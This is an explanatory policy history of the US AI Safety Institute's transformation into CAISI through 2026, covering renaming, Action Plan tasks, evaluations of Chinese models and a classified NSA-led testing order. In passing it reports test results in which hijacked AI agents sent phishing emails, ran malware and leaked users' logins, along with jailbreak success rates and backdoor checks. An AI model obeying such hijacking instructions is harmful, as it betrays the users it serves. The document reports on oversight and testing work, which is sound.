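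The change of government clearly caused the edits. The phrase "ideological bias" comes from Trump's January order, and the center still had its old name at the time. Biometric Update lists national security and economic competitiveness among the goals of the shift, but neither account ties the edits to a particular security risk. The edits removed "AI safety" along with "fairness", even though the center's published tests had not covered social bias. Whoever edited the agreement seems to have treated the two terms as part of the same political vocabulary.

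Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that bias is a measurable fault in a product. She and her colleagues had given ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Its replies to varieties other than standard American and British English showed 9% lower comprehension and 25% more demeaning content. In a separate study of image generators, only 16% of the pictures of financial analysts included women, who make up about 44% of the profession in the US. Smith argued that neglecting bias would defeat the administration's aim of human flourishing, because biased systems work worse for many Americans and people who distrust such systems use them less.

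Whitford (2025) reports in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the "ideological bias" directive was reaching NIST's own scientists as well as their partners. The consortium kept "safety" in its name until May 2026, when it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop. NIST required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes, and restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

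### Lutnick's six functions

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that the administration had chosen that name, and that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, on 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Because the name changed so late, officials probably did not derive it from a plan for different work. "Standards" does fit what Lutnick had told senators at his confirmation hearing, where he praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, in which the rest of the world would follow American standards.

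The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps the center inside NIST and lists six functions. Some closely resemble work the center had already done.

| Function in June 2025 | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems | Guidelines for safety and trustworthiness, including watermarks for AI-made content |
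| Voluntary agreements with companies, and unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, published cyber and biology tests, and chemical security through the TRAINS taskforce |
| Assessments of US and adversary AI, the use of foreign AI and international competition | Not in the founding plans |
| Checks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not in the founding plans |
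| Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security, the White House science office and intelligence agencies | TRAINS, which already included the NSA |
| Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US dominance of AI standards | Shared methods and tests with allied governments |

The testing of American models continued mostly unchanged. Agreements with companies stayed voluntary, and cyber and biology had already been central to the center's published work in 2024. The main change was Lutnick's instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks", which gives priority to dangers that testers can now show in an experiment over those that researchers only predict. His examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which all concern misuse more than accidents. He did not mention bias. Nor did he mention the loss of human control, which Peter Kyle had called catastrophic when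 he renamed the UK institute in Munich. Lutnick did not rule out other risks, since he introduced his examples with "such as".

Lutnick gave the center the lead on only "unclassified" evaluations, which left room for other agencies to run classified ones, such as the cyber tests that Biden had assigned to the NSA. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still described the center's tests as unclassified. Unclassified results don't have to be published, however, and he did not commit to publishing them.

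The center's formal partnerships shifted slightly toward intelligence. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments already belonged to TRAINS. Lutnick added the "Intelligence Community", the collective term for the US intelligence agencies, of which the NSA is only one. He did not name the National Institutes of Health, the only health body among the taskforce's first members, but his list was not exhaustive. As in TRAINS, the agencies were to help develop and conduct tests.

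The work on foreign AI was a clearer departure. The center was to check adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can set off) and for signs of "malign foreign influence". This is ordinary security work, and a government that lets its staff use foreign models has good reason to do it. The center was also to study the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition, which is closer to market research or intelligence analysis than to safety testing. Findings from either kind of work could help American companies compete with Chinese rivals for customers.

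Opposing foreign regulation has even less to do with testing. Under Biden, the center had helped bring allied governments into a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Now it was to defend US companies against some of those governments' rules, which could mean opposing requirements that American developers submit to tests much like the center's own.

### National security and "censorship"

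Lutnick introduced these changes by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In his next sentence he promised that the center would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, found the language "somewhat contradictory".

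The complaint describes the center's own record poorly. The center had no power to regulate, and its two big evaluations of 2024 did not cover misinformation or bias, which Republicans tended to associate with censorship. Lutnick gave no examples. He may have meant the reporting duty in Biden's order, which rested on a defence production law, or Biden's last limits on exports of AI chips, which the Commerce Department had moved to drop in May. If so, his sentences are compatible, because the government would impose fewer obligations in the name of security but would keep running security tests with companies that volunteered.

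The center's tests of American models shifted toward security less than Lutnick's list suggests, because most of that work was already about security. But the list has no equivalent to the broader programme Kelly described in March 2024. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), that programme was built around reducing the risks of AI, with attention to marking synthetic content so that people could tell it from the real thing.

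The turn to industry promotion was sharper. Since October 2024 the center had been the government's main contact for AI companies on voluntary safety testing. Lutnick widened its purpose to "harnessing and securing" the potential of commercial AI, and gave it a role in trade disputes. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce had argued that "safety fosters innovation". Lutnick treated past limits on companies as an obstacle to innovation, and kept the parts of the safety programme that he could describe as national security. The US put "innovation" in the institute's new name, where Britain had put "security", and included security among the center's tasks.

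### The first responses

Carson treated the change as a success. In a statement MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry groups and the public. He approved of the focus on vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from foreign as well as domestic models. He next wanted the center to have enough money and authority to do the job.

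Carson's group had campaigned against the layoffs and had an interest in presenting the work as something Trump could take credit for. In its statement, it traced NIST's work on frontier AI to Trump's first term. But Carson was largely right about the tests, and his point about money was practical. Axios reported in May that the administration had proposed cuts to NIST as a whole, while according to MacKenzie, the administration's budget outline kept funding for AI research.

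Paulo Carvao saw less continuity. In June he said the administration had kept its commitment to standards and moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". By 3 July Carvao (2025) was calling the new name a mark of "a deeper change in national priorities". He contrasted an approach based on long-term risks and public accountability with one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

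Carson was describing the center's tests and Carvao its purpose, so both can be right. Carvao's point about accountability also bears on secrecy, because a body that serves industry and government has less reason to publish than one that also answers to outsiders. In 2023 NIST spoke of collaborating with companies, agencies and "impacted communities". Lutnick named companies, evaluators and other agencies as the center's partners, but not universities, civil society or the public.

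The sharpest criticism came from Serena Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, a research group that studies the social effects of technology. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) argued that industry and national security were together displacing research on harms to ordinary people. In her view, governments were now guarding against harms that threaten the state. They would still deal with some harms to individuals, such as child sexual abuse images, but would not count discrimination as a threat to the nation.

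Oduro also gave evidence that this narrowing, which the Trump administration completed explicitly, had begun under Biden. NIST held a workshop in November 2023 to plan the center's research, and one of the proposed working groups was called "Society and Technology". She asked for bias and other civil society concerns to be part of every group's work. NIST did not adopt her suggestion, and the Society and Technology group later became "Safety & Security".

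### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, six months after Trump had ordered one. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan's main staff writer was Ball, who had worried in March about the center's survival. Axios (2025) read the plan as giving industry "the green light to move as rapidly as it wants", but the plan also gave the center a long list of additional work, much of it on security.

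The center's most important task was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. Cybersecurity Dive linked this task to fears of new cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) quotes the plan's reason, that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". This reason depends on models becoming more capable, so it would have applied under any government and whatever the center was called. The center was also to help the AI and cybersecurity industries include AI in the standards and equipment of cyber incident response teams.

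Another task in the plan brought the center closer to the intelligence agencies than anything in Lutnick's statement. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the center work with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects". NSA specialists had advised the center on its tests of o1 in 2024, but now the center was to contribute to intelligence work itself. The recommendation does not specify the center's role, which might amount to technical advice on what a foreign model can do.

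Under the plan, the center was also to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". This brought testing for political slant, a form of bias, back into the center's work, now focused on a foreign government. At the same time, NIST was to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration's rules against "ideological bias" themselves resembled censorship.

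Some work on AI safety returned under more technical names. The center was to collaborate with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, and the National Science Foundation on understanding what happens inside models, keeping AI systems under control, and making them withstand deliberate attack. The plan justified this research on military grounds, since commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Even so, research on controlling AI addresses a danger that Lutnick had left off his list of examples.

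The plan gave academics a part in the technical work, though Oduro had feared in June that they would be shut out. The center was to hold meetings at least twice a year where federal agencies and researchers could share what they had learned about evaluations. It was also to help organize a hackathon where people from American universities would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. Neither provision gave outside researchers a say in which harms the center should study.

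Groups concerned with catastrophic risk welcomed the plan. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, listed the national security evaluations first among the plan's highlights, but said its value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, also praised the center's leading role in those evaluations.

Carrying out the plan would be hard for an agency that had faced the loss of hundreds of staff in February. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* found that nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations involved the Commerce Department. The federation praised the record of NIST and the center, but warned that the department faced "immense institutional challenges" in delivering what the White House had asked for.

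## What the US center published in its first year, August 2025–May 2026

The AI Action Plan included separate instructions for the center to test frontier models for national security risks and to publish evaluations of Chinese models. In keeping with that division, the center released detailed reports on Chinese models over the next ten months, but the public learned little about what it found in pre-release tests of American models.

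### Three reports on Chinese models

The first report, on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models in the same way. Some benchmarks were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in December, covering a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* came out on 1 May 2026. The figures in parentheses are the best American model's score for cyber tasks and the rate for the American comparison models as a group for jailbreaks.

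| | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models compared | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| Overall ability | Behind on almost every benchmark | Best Chinese model yet, but behind leading American ones | Best Chinese model yet, about eight months behind |
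| Cyber tasks | 40% (73.5%) | 40% (73.5%) | 32% (71%), on a different test |
| Cost | One American model 35% cheaper for similar performance | Not reported | Cheaper than a similar American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| Agents obeying a hijacker | 12 times as likely as American models | Not reported | Not reported |
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | 94% (8%) | Not reported | Not reported |
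| Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many as American models | About 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English | Not reported |
| Adoption | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | A tenth of DeepSeek R1's downloads after a month | Not reported |

The first report's most striking results were on security. In its hijacking tests, AI agents working on a user's task encountered malicious instructions designed to divert them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on the user's login details. NIST's announcement gives only a twelvefold ratio for these tests, without the underlying rates needed to judge how large the danger is. The ratio could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

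The jailbreak figures are more informative because they are actual rates, but they cover only one common technique for getting around a model's safeguards. In late 2024, the center's testers attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with jailbreaks that worked in most cases. The 2025 comparison therefore shows that DeepSeek's safeguards failed against a basic attack, but not that American safeguards would hold against a skilled one.

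Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went well beyond these findings, saying that "American AI dominates" and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", although the center had tested models from only one foreign company. But the evaluators called their results preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

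The Kimi report was shorter and drier. The center published it five weeks after Moonshot released the model, and judged the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The scores support this only in part. Kimi tied with V3.1 on one cyber benchmark, but it scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7% on another, and it beat every American model in the comparison on one of the two mathematics tests. The censorship results depended on the language of the questions, and a tester who used only English would have found the model fairly uncensored. The center had added questions since September and warned readers not to compare the new censorship scores with the old ones.

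### How the center measured an eight-month gap

The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had the most developed method. The center borrowed from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

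The center fitted these values to its test results and converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By this measure, Opus 4.6's odds of solving a task were about three times V4's, and GPT-5.5's were more than ten times V4's. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

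DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The center explained that its tests included tasks nobody could have trained on, and that it had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. That is a good answer to a charge of picking favourable tests, but the size of the gap it found still depends heavily on a few benchmarks. V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the report's nine benchmarks and trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three.

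Two of those three benchmarks are not public. On the third, a set of hacking challenges, the center estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks. The center gave equal weight to five subject areas, but two of them, cyber and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each in the nine-benchmark comparison. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the tests that most affect the result. The center said it would describe its private software test, PortBench, in more detail later.

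The cost comparison was also narrow. The center excluded American models that were much weaker on public benchmarks or much more expensive per token, the unit of text by which companies charge, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. Depending on the benchmark, V4 was anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. Still, the center published a result that favoured a Chinese company, seven months after reporting the opposite about DeepSeek's earlier models. This is evidence that the reports were not simply advertising for American AI.

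Coverage narrowed with each report. The first covered ability, cost, security, censorship and adoption, while the May report covered only ability and cost. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to object that the center had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had specifically asked for such work (Khanna, 2026). The plan's words "as appropriate" gave officials discretion to stop. Officials may have decided not to publish the results or not to run the tests.

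### Guidance on AI agents

The center was more open about how to test and secure AI than about its own test results. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the center had asked for public comment on deploying AI agents securely, a problem that the DeepSeek hijacking tests had illustrated. NIST also launched an initiative to let people adopt agents with confidence, have agents act securely on a user's behalf, and make different companies' agents work together. The international network that had begun as a group of AI safety institutes published a list of good practices and open questions on measuring AI.

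NIST had traditionally worked this way. A request for comment lets a university or a civil society group challenge a draft before it becomes guidance. Outsiders had no similar way to challenge the tests of unreleased models, and they did not know which models the center had tested or what it had looked for.

### What share of the evaluations became public

On 5 May 2026 the center said it had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which gave the number, did not list the models, define an evaluation or separate tests done under Biden from those done under Trump. The number included tests done both before and after release, so Görgen (2026) overstated the center's claim in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* by describing them all as pre-deployment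 tests.

By then the center had published at least five reports on named models. Two, written with the UK institute in late 2024, covered American models, and the other three covered Chinese ones. If the center's total includes all five, about one evaluation in eight led to a public report. But the total may cover only tests done under agreements with developers, since the center gave it straight after describing those agreements. The center had announced no agreement with DeepSeek or Moonshot, so in that case only the two 2024 reports would count, or less than one in twenty. A handful of shorter publications would not change either estimate much.

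The center generally published its results on foreign models and kept those on American ones private. But its reports on Chinese models included some American models for comparison. In those reports, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a difficult set of hacking challenges. These American models were already on sale, though, and the tests were ordinary benchmarks on which they mostly beat their rivals. The private results were more sensitive. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" gave the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it could see what the models could do without them.

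Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by the US center. Transformer took this as a sign that the UK institute was better at the work. But the center may have reported its findings privately or asked the companies not to mention them.

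This pattern can be explained without classification. The center can download an open Chinese model and publish its scores without permission, but it relies on American companies to grant early access voluntarily, and they have commercial reasons to keep unreleased products quiet. Officials also had more to gain from reports in which American models outperformed Chinese ones. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had both accepted detailed public reports in 2024, so company secrecy cannot be the whole reason. The center's new name can't explain the gap, because the last full report on an American model appeared in December 2024, six months before Lutnick announced the change.

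### Mythos changes the White House's mind

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the center's private work a White House concern. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to only about 40 organisations. Officials feared that inexperienced hackers could use such a model to attack banks, government agencies or the electricity grid. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so limiting access to Mythos could not contain the problem for long.

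The White House now considered measures it had spent a year opposing, including an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block them. White House staff briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos to another 70 organisations, both on national security grounds and because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve its existing users and the government.

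This is the clearest case in the center's history of a more capable model changing policy, because the president, the center's name and its official functions were the same as in the previous autumn. But Mythos did not start every part of the change. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI for federal, state and local government. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that work on it had begun before Mythos appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*).

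### A director removed within days

The center also changed leaders in April, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic. Axios later wrote that he was reportedly pushed out after four days, and MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials had asked him to resign. But the department told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it decided "to move in a different direction" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

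The most likely reason for Burns's removal is a previous job at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk, a label that discourages the government from using its products. Khanna wrote that many people attributed the removal to hostility towards Anthropic, but no official publicly gave that reason. The center lost a specialist in frontier models at a time when officials were struggling to understand one of those models.

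His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technology research. His background was more in defence and research than in intelligence, so his appointment is poor evidence that the spy agencies were taking over the center.

### The May agreements and the deleted page

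On 5 May, in Fall's first major announcement, the center disclosed the 40 evaluations and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. All five companies participated voluntarily.

The center moved closer to the security agencies in two ways. First, NIST wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Eleven months earlier, Lutnick had given the center the lead on unclassified tests. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested" in classified environments, but NIST's wording doesn't establish that every test would be classified. Second, NIST wrote that evaluators from across government "may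 participate" in the tests and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, whereas the NSA had only advised on the o1 evaluation in 2024.

The announcement contained no promise to publish results, and by Friday 8 May the center had taken the page down. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link led to an error message the following Monday and later to the center's general website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately answer her questions.

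*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the center removed the page because of "sensitivity" at the White House. News outlets had already covered the agreements and NIST had emailed the announcement to subscribers, so deleting the page did little to keep them secret. The removal looks more like a sign of who could speak for the government on AI testing than an attempt to hide what the companies had agreed to.

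### Who should lead the testing

Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Post on 11 May, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, that the administration was "sharply split" over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. One person called the dispute a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. The Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, but Commerce officials opposed it.

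Commerce argued that it already had a working system. Longer extracts from the Post's report, in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), mention the center's testing methods and its staff with advanced degrees. The center also had the companies' cooperation, which Commerce's friendly attitude to industry probably helped secure. That attitude is also a weakness. Lutnick was responsible for both testing American models for dangers and promoting them abroad, and the Post noted that moving the work to the intelligence agencies could bring closer scrutiny of security risks.

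The intelligence agencies' strongest claim was their expertise in hacking, the ability that had caused the alarm. The NSA was already testing Mythos, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), even though it belongs to the department that had labelled Anthropic a risk. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the agency early access to the most capable hacking tools, but he also wanted Commerce to have a role. His argument supports letting the NSA use such models, but not letting it decide whether they are safe for everyone else.

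Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thought the agencies should take part in testing but not be in charge of it. The NSA is not the obvious judge of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and AI affects the whole economy. TRAINS, which brought the NSA together with energy and health agencies, already offered a way to arrange this. Uren's proposal seems the best answer on expertise, but it does not settle who would control the results.

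Görgen, a Brazilian government specialist in public policy, objected mainly to the secrecy. He argued that testing was moving from a civilian body to agencies that cannot publish their evaluations and are exempt from freedom of information requests. He overstated the exemption, because the NSA is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, although the law lets it refuse almost any request about its activities. His comparison also makes the center seem more open than it was, since it had left most of its own evaluations unpublished. But the center could choose to publish, as it had with DeepSeek and Kimi, while an intelligence agency treats its work as classified by default.

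Officials disagreed not only about who should test models but also about whether companies could refuse. One source told the Post that some people in the intelligence agencies wanted mandatory tests. In early May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that models, like new drugs, should be released only "after they've been proven safe". The idea alarmed the industry, and within hours Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the administration was "re-litigating everything on AI policy".

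By the third week of May, the intelligence agencies seemed to be winning control of model testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) reported that an order due within days would probably have the NSA handle classified tests of models that companies volunteered. According to Görgen's more specific account of a leaked draft, the NSA would do the testing, while NIST, the National Cyber Director's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would define which models the order covered. The government would get access 90 days before launch, but the draft ruled out any mandatory licence.

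On 21 May, hours before the ceremony, Trump postponed signing the executive order, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Lawfare reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had no advance notice of the decision. It also cited earlier reports that several officials and industry figures doubted he had the technical expertise to lead on AI. Trump signed the order on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, with a classified testing process that included the NSA. Later that month Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings.

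## The order to stop publishing and the classified testing process, June–November 2026

Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and gave the main decision in that process to the director of the NSA. A week after President Trump signed the order on 2 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The executive order contains no such instruction and does not mention the center.

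### What the order set up

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and to design a voluntary framework for the companies that develop such models. The order does not otherwise define "covered frontier model", so a company cannot tell from the text whether its model will be covered.

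Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. The partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies. The 30-day limit covers only the period before the partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

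An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. The investor David Sacks dropped his opposition once the White House cut this to 30 days, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, an analysis by the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute in New York. By the UK institute's 2024 estimates, a month is enough for automated tests and some manual work, but probably not for full red-teaming as well.

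The order divides the work among several agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It separately directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

| Body | Classified benchmarking | Voluntary framework | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design it; its director sets the threshold | Helps design it | Advises |
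| CISA | Helps design it; advises on the threshold | Helps design it | Advises |
| Treasury | Helps design it | Helps design it | Sets it up |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on design and threshold | Advises | Advises |
| White House science adviser | Advises on design and threshold | Advises | No role named |
| NIST | Advises on design | Advises | No role named |

Analysts disagreed about which agency the order put in charge. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a group of agencies led by the NSA, an intelligence agency, which makes the final decision instead of a civilian body like NIST. The Brennan Center thought the order relied on the Treasury to lead because CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It doubted that the Treasury, which knows the threats to banks, had the expertise to lead the whole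 government on AI risks. On the classified tests, the order's text supports Ropes & Gray's reading, since only the NSA's director has a decision to make.

Under the order, the NSA's director would decide which models were dangerous enough for special treatment, whereas in late 2024 the agency had only advised on the center's tests of o1. This transferred authority to an intelligence agency, though only over hacking. The order's benchmarks did not cover biological or chemical weapons, which remained part of the center's job. The order also left in place the center's agreements with five AI companies.

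Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that further extended the NSA's role. The memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research service thought this could include joint testing. It saw the order as continuing a move from AI safety, in the sense of giving systems human values, towards protecting AI from external threats.

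The research service also found gaps in the order. Developers could decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about the strongest models on government computers would give attackers a new target. The Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

The order's third section does not authorize a compulsory licence for new models. But on 12 June, before the voluntary process existed, the Commerce Department's export control office ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Brennan Center argued that a developer could in theory still release a model over the government's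 objections, but that companies now knew the possible consequences of doing so.

### The instruction to the center

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts the Journal's 9 June story that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. The instruction came as concern grew that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

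According to Gizmodo, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause had no announced end date. It might have ended on 1 August, when the order's 60 days ran out, or lasted much longer, since the order required the agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmarks.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources for the instruction and the reasons for it. On the record, the White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", and did not confirm the pause. The report is still credible. The Journal named a senior official, Huston did not dispute the report in her reply, and a month earlier the center had taken down its announcement of new testing agreements, reportedly because of White House "sensitivity".

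The motive is less certain than the instruction. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, and the newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In May, Cairncross's office had proposed putting a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. He therefore had both bureaucratic and security reasons to want the center to publish less, and it is hard for outsiders to separate the two.

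The pause in publishing was separate from the classified process, although it was meant to last while officials set that process up. The order made the benchmarking process classified, whereas the reported instruction only required the center to withhold its reports, a decision that outsiders cannot appeal. No public account shows that anyone classified those reports, and the center's earlier ones had been posted directly on NIST's website. Some of its results may have been classified for other reasons, because its May 2026 agreements provided for testing in classified environments.

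The center had not published a full report on an American model since December 2024, so it had already been keeping its most sensitive results private for 18 months before the pause. The public mainly stood to lose the reports on Chinese models, the latest of which had come out on 1 May.

### The arguments over the pause

The concern the Journal reported suggests a serious case for the pause, although Huston did not defend it. An attacker can use a report that scores several models on hacking tasks to choose a model, and an account of how the testers got the best results may help him repeat them. These risks mattered less in 2024, when o1 solved under half of the center's cyber tasks. By 2026, models could find serious flaws in software that banks and hospitals used. If a tester publishes what a model can find before the owners have repaired their systems, attackers have more time to exploit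 the flaws.

Another reason to wait was that the NSA was choosing its secret benchmarks and threshold that summer. If the center had kept publishing scores on similar tests, outsiders might have been able to estimate how strong a model had to be before the government treated it as covered.

These arguments are strongest for tests of unreleased models with their safeguards removed, but the center did not publish those results anyway. They are much weaker for tests of Chinese models that anyone can download. An attacker can test DeepSeek's models directly and learns little from reading that they trail American ones by eight months, though the same report may be quite useful to a company choosing software. The center could also have published the scores and withheld the details of its methods, as the UK institute did with much of its cyber testing in 2024.

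Senator Ted Budd argued for publishing in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. He wrote that open findings help later researchers and the outside groups that AI companies bring in to probe their models for weaknesses. He thought the center had become a trusted resource for those companies. It had also publicly compared Chinese and American models, and its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

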